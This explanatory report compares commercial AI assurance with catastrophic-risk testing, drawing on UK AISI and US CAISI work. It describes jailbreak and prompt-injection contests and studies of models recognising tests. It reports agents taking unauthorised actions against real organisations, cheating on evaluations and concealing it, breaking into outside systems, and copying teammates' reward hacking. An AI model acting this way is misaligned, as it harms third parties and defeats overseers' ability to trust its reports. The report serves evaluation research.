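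Testers can use this reasoning to decide where to look, but nobody has good numbers to put into it. Few groups have attempted such attacks, governments classify much of what they know about them, and the steps are rarely independent. Littlewood and Strigini warned that when engineers calculate a system's reliability from its parts, the result depends on whether they described the system correctly. Calculating the risk from paths to harm has the same weakness, because it leaves out any path that nobody thought of. Research on past failures would help, as would regularly bringing in new specialists to look for paths the institute has missed.

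### What the models can do

Testers next give the model tasks that require the same skills as the hard steps. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of such tests.

| Tasks | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% solved, late 2023 | 50% solved, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take an expert over an hour | Under 5% solved, late 2023 | Over 40% solved, mid-2025 |
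| Simplified steps of self-replication | Under 5% solved, early 2023 | Over 60% solved, summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts, 2022 | 60% above them, 2025 |

The experts scored only 38% on these biology questions, so a model that did 60% better still got about four in ten wrong.

Cyber capability has advanced fastest since then. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures it by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024; three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted. The institute could not measure precisely how much better, because both models solved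 nearly everything in a test suite whose longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

It also uses "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in six of ten attempts. It completed another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

Ten attempts would be almost useless to the bank's auditor, because six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 31% to 83%. But for a tester of catastrophic risk, one genuine success is enough to show that the capability exists, while a run of failures is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Success on the simulated networks doesn't show that the model could rob a well-defended bank, because those networks had no active defences and the model started with access to them.

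Researchers here most need a supply of harder tests. UK AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and few timings by real experts, and longer tasks cost more to build and time. The institute is developing harder ranges with active defences, but these may not stay difficult for long if models keep improving at this rate.

### Getting the most out of a model

The simplest form of elicitation is a larger token allowance. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the best models could reliably complete cyber tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours with 50 million.

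At a doubling every 4.7 months, a sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress. A tester who sets the token allowance too low might therefore report roughly what the best models could do a year earlier. The error also grows over time, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones did.

Better tools and instructions can also improve a model's performance. The institute's staff once spent two weeks improving the software around a leading model and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. UK AISI points out that evaluators can't tell from a pass rate alone how much more such engineering could improve performance. Its staff increasingly read the records of what an agent did, partly to find bugs that stopped it from finishing.

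If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit, though someone may still find a better way to use the model. Scores can also be too high. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Researchers still lack a reliable way to predict high-compute results from low-compute runs, and a rule for deciding when a tester has tried hard enough. Even a diligent tester is at a disadvantage, because outsiders can keep trying for years after a model's release.

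### Whether a model helps people

A model can answer virology questions better than a virologist and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps by comparing people who have one with people who do not. The largest laboratory trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and frontier models without their usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices worked without a teacher on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

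Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, and got further through nearly every procedure. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6.

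This is weak evidence that models do not help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. So few people finished in either group that the trial would probably not have detected a doubling of the completion rate. With a baseline of 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, which is four times as many participants in total as this one had. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but only for novices using the models of mid-2025.

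Models help far more with written and computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks, and those with models were about four times as accurate as those without. UK AISI found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol than people with only the internet. So far, models seem much better at conveying knowledge that can be written down than skills that people have to learn with their hands. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

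A study also needs a rule, set in advance, for how much uplift is too much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, defines who counts as a non-expert, which scenarios are serious enough and what improvement is material. The team then asked people with a little scientific training to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Some of the instructions reached expert standard, but the team confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

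Setting the threshold first is good practice, because a developer that chooses it afterwards can always call the observed effect small. But the experts graded plans, and a plan they rate highly may still fail in the laboratory, as the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests.

The biggest gap is in studies of experts, who need less help to become dangerous. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, expects such studies to be much harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The same author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether quick benchmark tests predict how much a model helps people in practice. That would work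 only for models whose developers can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do for a model that anybody can download.

### Safeguards and tendencies

If a model could help an attacker, its developer has to show that safeguards would prevent this. Testers play the attacker and look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's refusals and filters. They usually measure how long an expert needs to find one that works for many harmful requests. By late 2025, UK AISI had found such a jailbreak in every system it had tested. However, the time needed to get help with biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two systems released six months apart.

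Seven hours of expert work is good evidence that a casual user would fail, but not that a determined group would, or anyone who can copy a method an expert has already published. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that finds jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, so hours of human effort may soon be the wrong measure. Researchers do not yet know how to convert a tester's hours into the chance that a real attacker succeeds before the developer notices.

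Tests of tendencies check whether an AI agent causes harm that nobody asked for. A tester puts the agent in a simulated workplace where it could break the rules and counts how often it does. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in these simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

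A similar incident had already happened outside a simulation. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. It later investigated a supply-chain attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

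The incident proves that such behaviour is possible, but its conditions were deliberately permissive, so it is a bad basis for estimating how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Simulations produce a rate of misbehaviour, but only for the situations someone thought to build. For that rate to be useful, researchers would have to know which situations agents meet in real work and how often. The bank auditor has the same problem with synthetic customers, though less is at stake there.

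### When a model recognises the test

A tendency test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from UK AISI, tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model was shown 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three companies' model families scored highest in its family.

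This shows that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not that they wonder about it unprompted or act on the suspicion. The evidence on whether suspecting a test changes their behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. But the researchers found no systematic influence of these suspicions on outcomes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites some experiments in which the effect varied in size and direction between models, and others in which it was small at most.

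The possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test weakens some conclusions, even if the effect is uncertain. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves that an average score cannot show whether this happens. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, the rate there is 25%. More tests of the same kind would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not reveal the difference.

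A model that completes an attack in a test has shown it can do so, whether or not it believed it was being tested. Claims that a model rarely does something are much less reliable, because it may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. Most reassuring findings about models' tendencies are claims of this kind. A low capability score could also mislead if the model underperformed on purpose. By December 2025, UK AISI had seen models do this when told to, but never spontaneously. Researchers need test settings that match real use closely enough to estimate how much behaviour differs between the two, but some dangerous tasks have no real-world setting to match.

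### Two kinds of safety case

A safety case assembles all this evidence into an argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. UK AISI published a template in November 2024 for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument from inability has three parts: a catastrophe of this kind requires the model to do a certain task, tests designed to draw out its best performance show that it cannot, so the model does not create this risk. This argument has the advantage that it does not depend on who uses the model or how well its filters work.

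The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability holds only temporarily. If the danger begins when models can reliably complete eight-hour cyber tasks, and today's best model manages one hour, the argument would fail for new models after three doublings in task length, or about 14 months at 4.7 months per doubling. It can also fail for an existing model when tokens become cheaper or someone builds better tools around the model. In biology, much of the argument no longer holds. Developers used to point out that their models did worse than experts on benchmarks, but models now do better than experts on most of them, according to the METR article. The remaining argument is that laboratory work is difficult, and the best public evidence for that is a small trial of old models.

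In an argument from safeguards, the developer accepts that the model can cause harm and has to show that it refuses dangerous requests, that attackers cannot easily get round the refusals, that staff will find and close new gaps quickly, and that nobody can steal the model. UK AISI published an example of such a safety case in May 2025. Greater capability does not automatically defeat the argument, but it does not strengthen it either, since the institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. The argument can fail as soon as someone discovers a new jailbreak, so the developer has to keep testing for as long as the model is available.

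Safeguards also protect the public only while every model of similar ability has them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can cheaply remove its refusals. In July 2026 UK AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, even perfect safeguards on a closed model would delay wide access to its cyber abilities by about half a year. The delay is still valuable if hospitals and banks use it to repair their systems.

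Neither argument comes with an accepted way of combining the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that engineers combined test results, good practice and past experience informally and often unconvincingly. They found that combining them rigorously justifies more confidence than any single source does, but not dramatically more. A safety case improves on informal judgement by making the reasoning easier to criticise, but it provides no method for turning a benchmark score, a small uplift trial and seven hours of attempted jailbreaks into a probability of catastrophe. Such a method is probably the most important piece of missing research for a minister who has to decide whether a release is acceptable.

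### Time, computing power and secrecy

According to the METR article, developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. An eight-week trial cannot fit into that period, and even an automated cyber test needs time for elicitation. Institutes therefore need access to a model before its training is complete, under agreements such as those the US Commerce Department has signed, and then access to the final version. They need both because a later version can do more than an earlier one, as when the later version of Mythos Preview completed a range that the earlier one could not.

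Assessing catastrophic risk also takes a lot of computing power. No model that UK AISI tested could finish its 20-hour range with fewer than 30 million tokens, and testers have to repeat each task several times, with several token limits, for every new model. On one outside test, in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens.

For weapons risks, qualified testers are probably the scarcest resource. A tester has to know which step toward a weapon is hardest and whether a model's answer would work, and few people without security clearance know either. An institute that relies on classified knowledge cannot publish its most important questions, so outside scientists cannot check whether they are good, and the institute faces less scrutiny than the bank's auditor. A second government with cleared staff can provide some of the missing criticism.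 In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

Finally, the tests need a secure place to run. An agent with open internet access and weakened safeguards shows more realistically what an attacker could do, but the July incident showed that it can also harm people outside the laboratory. On 1 October UK AISI described the security changes it had made since the incident and said that work remained.

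## Which research serves both purposes?

The bank's auditor and the tester of weapons risks can easily share equipment, because both need a safe place to run an agent and a full record of what it did. Results are harder to share, because a result serves both purposes only if it would change a conclusion in each kind of work. Much less research does that than you would expect from the shared methods.

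### Software and statistics

UK AISI's Inspect is open-source software for running evaluations. A tester specifies the tasks, the agent's tools and the scoring rule, and Inspect runs the model and records each step. It works the same way whether the task is to steal a password or refund a fee. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the international network's third joint test. The network used Inspect for one part, and Singapore ran the other on its own toolkit, Moonshot, so a shared tool is convenient but not essential.

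Commercial assurance and catastrophic-risk work can also use the same statistical methods. UK AISI's HiBayES software estimates how much each test setting affects the results, while allowing for differences between tasks and similarities among tasks from the same benchmark. A bank auditor who tests several dialogues per customer similarly needs to allow for differences between customers and similarities among each customer's dialogues. In the joint test, the choice of benchmark affected success far more than the wording of the agent's instructions or the removal of a tool.

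The two evaluators would still summarise the same data differently. On 45 of 79 hacking tasks in one benchmark, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. If an agent completes a task in 20% of attempts, the auditor would report that it fails 80% of the time. The tester of catastrophic risk would calculate that an attacker with ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both can use the data if the laboratory publishes every attempt's result, not just an average.

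### The network's joint tests of agents

The joint test covered both kinds of work. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led one on hacking. The network first published results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The Singapore-led strand tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. Others were harmless but ambiguous, such as sending a document to someone who shares a name with other contacts. All the tools were simulated. Two other models and people graded the agents.

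The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Results were slightly better in English overall, but not for both models. The AI graders' judgments differed from the human graders' on 15% to 41% of tasks and were usually too lenient. The AI graders classified one task, an instruction for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, as a harmless request.

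Those results would worry a bank, but they are harder to interpret as evidence about catastrophic risk. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using the tools incorrectly, so a more competent model could raise its pass rate without becoming more cautious. A combined score is enough for the buyer, because a failed task is a defect whatever the cause. A tester of catastrophic risk needs separate figures for refusal and incompetence, because a model that is willing to commit fraud but not competent enough to complete it becomes more dangerous as it improves. Seah and colleagues suggest reporting a pass rate for each type of scenario, which would help both the buyer and the tester.

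The hacking strand mainly tested how evaluation settings, such as the token limit, affect results. One model reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, but doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely helped. Newer models gain much more from extra tokens, so the institutes will have to repeat this work, and it makes sense to divide it among them.

### Malicious instructions

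In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent that reads it may follow them. A criminal could hide instructions in a payment reference that a bank's agent reads. An agent that operates software for a power grid would have the same weakness, with much worse consequences. The attack and the fix are similar in both cases, so evidence from one applies well to the other.

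UK AISI and the security start-up Gray Swan ran a public contest in spring 2025 to make AI agents misbehave. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). In another contest, Gray Swan counted an attack as successful only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

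Even a 0.5% attack success rate is not very safe against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The bank can reduce the damage by capping refunds and blocking suspicious accounts. Anyone who deploys an agent in a power grid needs similar limits, but the bank's test results can't show whether those limits work.

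### Reward hacking as a defect

Reward hacking is the best case for shared research. Suppose the bank tells its agent to resolve 50 complaints, and the agent marks them all as resolved without answering them. The bank would see this as a defect, while a researcher on catastrophic risk would also see a sign that training rewarded the appearance of finished work. A more capable model with the same habit could do great damage where people cannot easily check its work.

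In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

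| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A buyer should take differences this large seriously, but the exact figures apply to these 25 scenarios, and repeating a scenario adds little information about other kinds of work. UK AISI ran five models 475 times each on hacking tasks, and The Decoder reported that they tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. In a third test, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in 0.3% of all its records for the same benchmark. These two figures differ partly because the first is a share of successful runs, while NIST's is a share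 of all runs.

Cheating by models distorts both commercial and catastrophic-risk evaluations. It can make a bank's agent look more reliable, or a model look better at hacking, than it is. In Kouremetis's tests, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

Both purposes also use the same methods to detect cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not consistently admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Many also cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Evaluators therefore have to read the record of the agent's actions, usually with another model's help. CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, built a tool for this and used it to search its old test records. It warned that its figures may leave out cheating the tool did not detect.

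Telling models not to cheat helps only partly. The strictest instructions Kouremetis tried reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning.

### From a cheating rate to a catastrophe

Gray Swan lists its reward-hacking test under "loss of control", one of its four categories of catastrophic risk, even though the tasks are ordinary. The headline of Cawley (2026) gives the reasoning behind such a classification: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and InternetUA reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, which would make the break-in a case of reward hacking that harmed a real company.

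A cheating rate is still a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because it doesn't measure severity. UK AISI reported that in its own incident that month, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8%, the same rate at which Gemini 4 Neon cheated on Gray Swan's much less harmful tasks. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified complaints from users about agents misbehaving, of which a classifier rated 3.4% severe and 41% negligible. These shares cannot be turned into rates, because nobody knows how many uses went without a complaint.

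A low rate is not proof of safety either. A model that wants what its developer wants and a model that wants a good grade behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart:

1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents which stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse.
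3. They gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 87% of the time, while the other copy did so 9% of the time. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training. These were unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, and the results don't estimate how current products behave. But they show why a model could score well on a cheating test by responding to what it believes the grader wants, which would not protect anyone once the grader is absent or mistaken.

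Developers have had trouble with this. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking task with no permitted solution. UK AISI had discovered the same idea by accident when it misconfigured a task, making it unsolvable, and the model tried to break into the institute's testing systems. The bank's auditor could copy the method with little effort by asking the agent for a refund that its rules make impossible, then checking whether it reports the problem.

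### Agents that copy one another

All the cheating rates above come from tests of agents working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied teams in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

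Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer turned down nearly every one, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

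Based on this study, a bank that plans to use a team of agents should test the team and keep faulty work out of the shared record. The study also gives people who test for catastrophic risks good reason to doubt results from single agents.

The study is weaker evidence that the agents had dangerous aims. Vaid found that many took acceptance as permission to cheat, and a single sentence explaining how the system accepted work raised cheating from 6% to 44%. The cheating did not always last. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The study's rates do not measure how likely agents are to cooperate in something catastrophic.

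### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations instead of its answers. If they could reliably detect when a model was breaking a rule on purpose, both the bank and the catastrophic-risk tester would benefit, but the methods are not yet that reliable. Vaid tried a simple method on a small open model, measuring how closely its internal state resembled that of a model told it may cheat. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, though the margins of error overlap.

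The other difficulty is that the bank pays to use a model over the internet and cannot see the model's internal state, so the developer or a government institute would have to do the work. The bank benefits only if they fix the fault or tell it what they found.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Some research seems to serve both purposes only because its scores rise with general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing". Ren and colleagues want safety research to focus on goals that general progress will not achieve on its own.

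This matters much less to the bank, which gains if a better model misstates fewer fees, whatever caused the improvement. It matters a great deal to a ministry with a small budget for catastrophic risk, because the ministry should not pay for improvements that developers will make for commercial reasons. The argument doesn't count against tests of dangerous capabilities, whose scores are supposed to rise with capability.

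Later results suggest that the problem depends on what a benchmark measures. AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating across five models, which are too few to rule out a moderate one. Its earlier jailbreak tests also suggested no clear link between capability and resistance to attack. Cheating and resistance to attack therefore seem to need research of their own. The criticism seems to apply more to the pass rates in the network's joint test, because larger models generally scored higher when the Korean institute varied model size.

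### How broad should the field be?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue against defining AI safety by existential risk. They warn that this definition may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt predictions of existential risk to resist safety measures. Their review of mostly peer-reviewed research found a great deal of work on practical problems in current systems, including interpretability and resistance to attack. They see this work as a continuation of older safety engineering.

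They are right that the subjects overlap, as in the work on malicious instructions. But a review of what researchers study cannot show that a result in one area is evidence in another. A ministry could accept their broad definition of the field and still need to decide which tests to pay for twice. Their view is also compatible with Ren and colleagues' argument, since a bias test can measure a problem that general progress will not fix and still have no bearing on catastrophe.

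### Work that hardly transfers

Weapons testing is of little use for ordinary assurance. A model's score for writing laboratory protocols would not help the bank judge its agent. Tests of safeguards are slightly more useful. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. An auditor could reuse the attack methods, but a filter that blocks help with chemical weapons will not stop an AI agent from revealing someone's account balance.

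Fairness tests for a particular sector are specific to commercial assurance. A bias audit of a lending agent depends on the bank's own applicants and on the legal definition of discrimination. A finding that the agent wrongly rejects more women than men is important to those women and to the regulator, but it doesn't help estimate whether the model could assist in making a pathogen. The scale of the harm that bias can do is a strong reason to fund these audits, even though their results aren't evidence about weapons or loss of control.

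| Line of research | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | Shared | It runs any task and records every step |
| Statistical methods | Shared | Both need to allow for similar tasks, though they report different summaries |
| Detecting cheating in test records | Shared | Cheating can invalidate either kind of result |
| Resistance to malicious instructions | Shared | The attacks and repairs are similar; the damage and the limits on it differ |
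| Reward hacking | Partly shared | The fault and the tests are common, but a rate does not measure severity or motive |
| Joint tests of agents | Partly shared | The methods transfer; the pass rates mix caution with competence |
| Interpretability | Partly shared | Both could use the results, but deployers usually lack access to the model's internals |
| Benchmarks that follow general capability | Partly shared | Buyers gain from better scores, but the scores are weak evidence of progress on safety |
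| Weapons-related testing | Separate | It needs secret knowledge and concerns abilities that ordinary products do not use |
| Sector-specific fairness tests | Separate | The results depend on one product, its customers and the law |

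## What happened when one US centre was given both jobs?

In the United States, one small office helps write guidance on testing commercial AI and also tests frontier models for weapons-related abilities. Between April and July 2026, it lost two directors and reportedly received an order to stop publishing some of its results. Its double mission may have caused these problems. But the office also had very little money, no legal powers of its own and close attention from the White House, any of which could have hurt an office with a single job.

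### A framework, then an institute

NIST started with the broad view of AI risk. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, helps organisations manage risks "to individuals, organizations, and society" (NIST 2026). The framework treats trustworthiness as a set of qualities, including reliability, safety, security, accountability, privacy and fairness. A bank could use it for a customer-service agent and a developer could use it for a frontier model, but it contains no test for whether a model can help build a weapon.

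The US AI Safety Institute was supposed to supply such tests. The government announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, lists the institute's first budget as $10 million and its consortium as having more than 280 organisations by December 2024. Developers voluntarily shared details of their models with the institute, under commitments they had made to the Biden administration.

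In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its mission statement, now on the web page NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes it industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. The centre's duties include:

- helping industry to develop voluntary standards;
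- making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security;
- comparing American AI with that of adversaries, and following the adoption of foreign systems;
- looking for backdoors and covert foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and working for American dominance of international standards.

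The list covers more than two jobs, since the last duty is trade promotion. It is also much narrower than the framework, because it does not mention bias, privacy or consumers. The centre took over the commercial work that matters most to developers. Consumer protection stayed with other bodies, such as the Federal Trade Commission or, for bank customers, the banking regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

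Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the change. Its president, Brad Carson, thought it reflected an understanding that innovation and security go together, but said lawmakers now had to give the centre enough resources and authority.

### Work that stayed elsewhere in NIST

Much of NIST's work on ordinary AI products never belonged to the centre. The Risk Management Framework has an Information Technology Laboratory web address, which is linked from NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that has since been retitled. Another division runs the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses hidden test data. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) credits NIST with the TEVV-Athlon method for designing assessments and doesn't mention the centre. NIST also has separate centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure, which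 it brought into the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up AI innovation (NIST, 2026).

The centre does some assurance work of its own. It asked for comments on draft advice about making tests valid, transparent and reproducible, published in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A bank's auditor could use this advice as readily as a weapons tester. According to a list of announcements by NIST, the centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI that federal agencies are considering buying. This may be its most direct link to commercial practice, because a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to do well in those tests even though no law requires it.

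The United States only partly combined the two jobs. It put frontier testing and some standards work in one centre, and left most work on ordinary products to other staff in the same agency.

### Two reports on Chinese models

The clearest example of CAISI's mixed purposes is its September 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which covered performance, cost, security and political content in one report. The centre tested a newer DeepSeek model in April 2026. The next month, Nextgov/FCW wrote that, in the centre's view, DeepSeek underperformed in areas such as accuracy, security and cost efficiency.

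Each of these subjects is reasonable to investigate, but they matter to different people. A company choosing a model needs to know its accuracy and price. A security official wants to know what an attacker could do with it, and a diplomat may care whether it repeats Chinese government positions. Readers of a report that combines all of this may simply conclude that the foreign model is worse, even though a high price and a political slant are unrelated. They may also wonder whether the tests were chosen neutrally, since the centre has a duty to promote American standards. Its mission statement covers foreign influence in Chinese models but not political slant in American ones.

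CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which examines a Chinese model that anyone can download, is more narrowly focused. It has sections on general capability, hacking, agent security and safeguards, but none on price or political content. It still mentions that Z.ai's market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion.

Some of the findings would help a buyer. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on the centre's own private software test, the model was significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6. None of the publicly available attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents took over an agent built on GLM-5.2.

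Other findings matter more for catastrophic risk. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that required building working attacks on software. It scored 21.4% on the main test of building such attacks, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

The centre also had the American models' outer layer of safeguards switched off for capability tests, but left it on for tests of security and safeguards, as a customer would find it. The report is decent evidence that one technical team can serve both purposes, at least for a model it can download without needing permission.

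### A difficult year

The main events of 2026 rest on evidence of very uneven quality.

| Month | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | A new director leaves within days | News agency report; the reason comes from unnamed people |
| May | Testing agreements with three developers | Official announcement |
| June | Executive order on frontier models | Public order |
| June | Instruction to stop some public reports | Unnamed people |
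| June to July | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Anthropic's statement and Commerce Department permission |
| July | The next director resigns | Commerce Department spokesperson |
| August | Government finishes its hacking tests | Unnamed White House official; details not given |
| October | Plan to move three officials to the White House | Unnamed White House official |
| November | Staff asked to report informally to the White House | Two unnamed former officials |

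The centre's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were its high point. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to the official announcement reproduced in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

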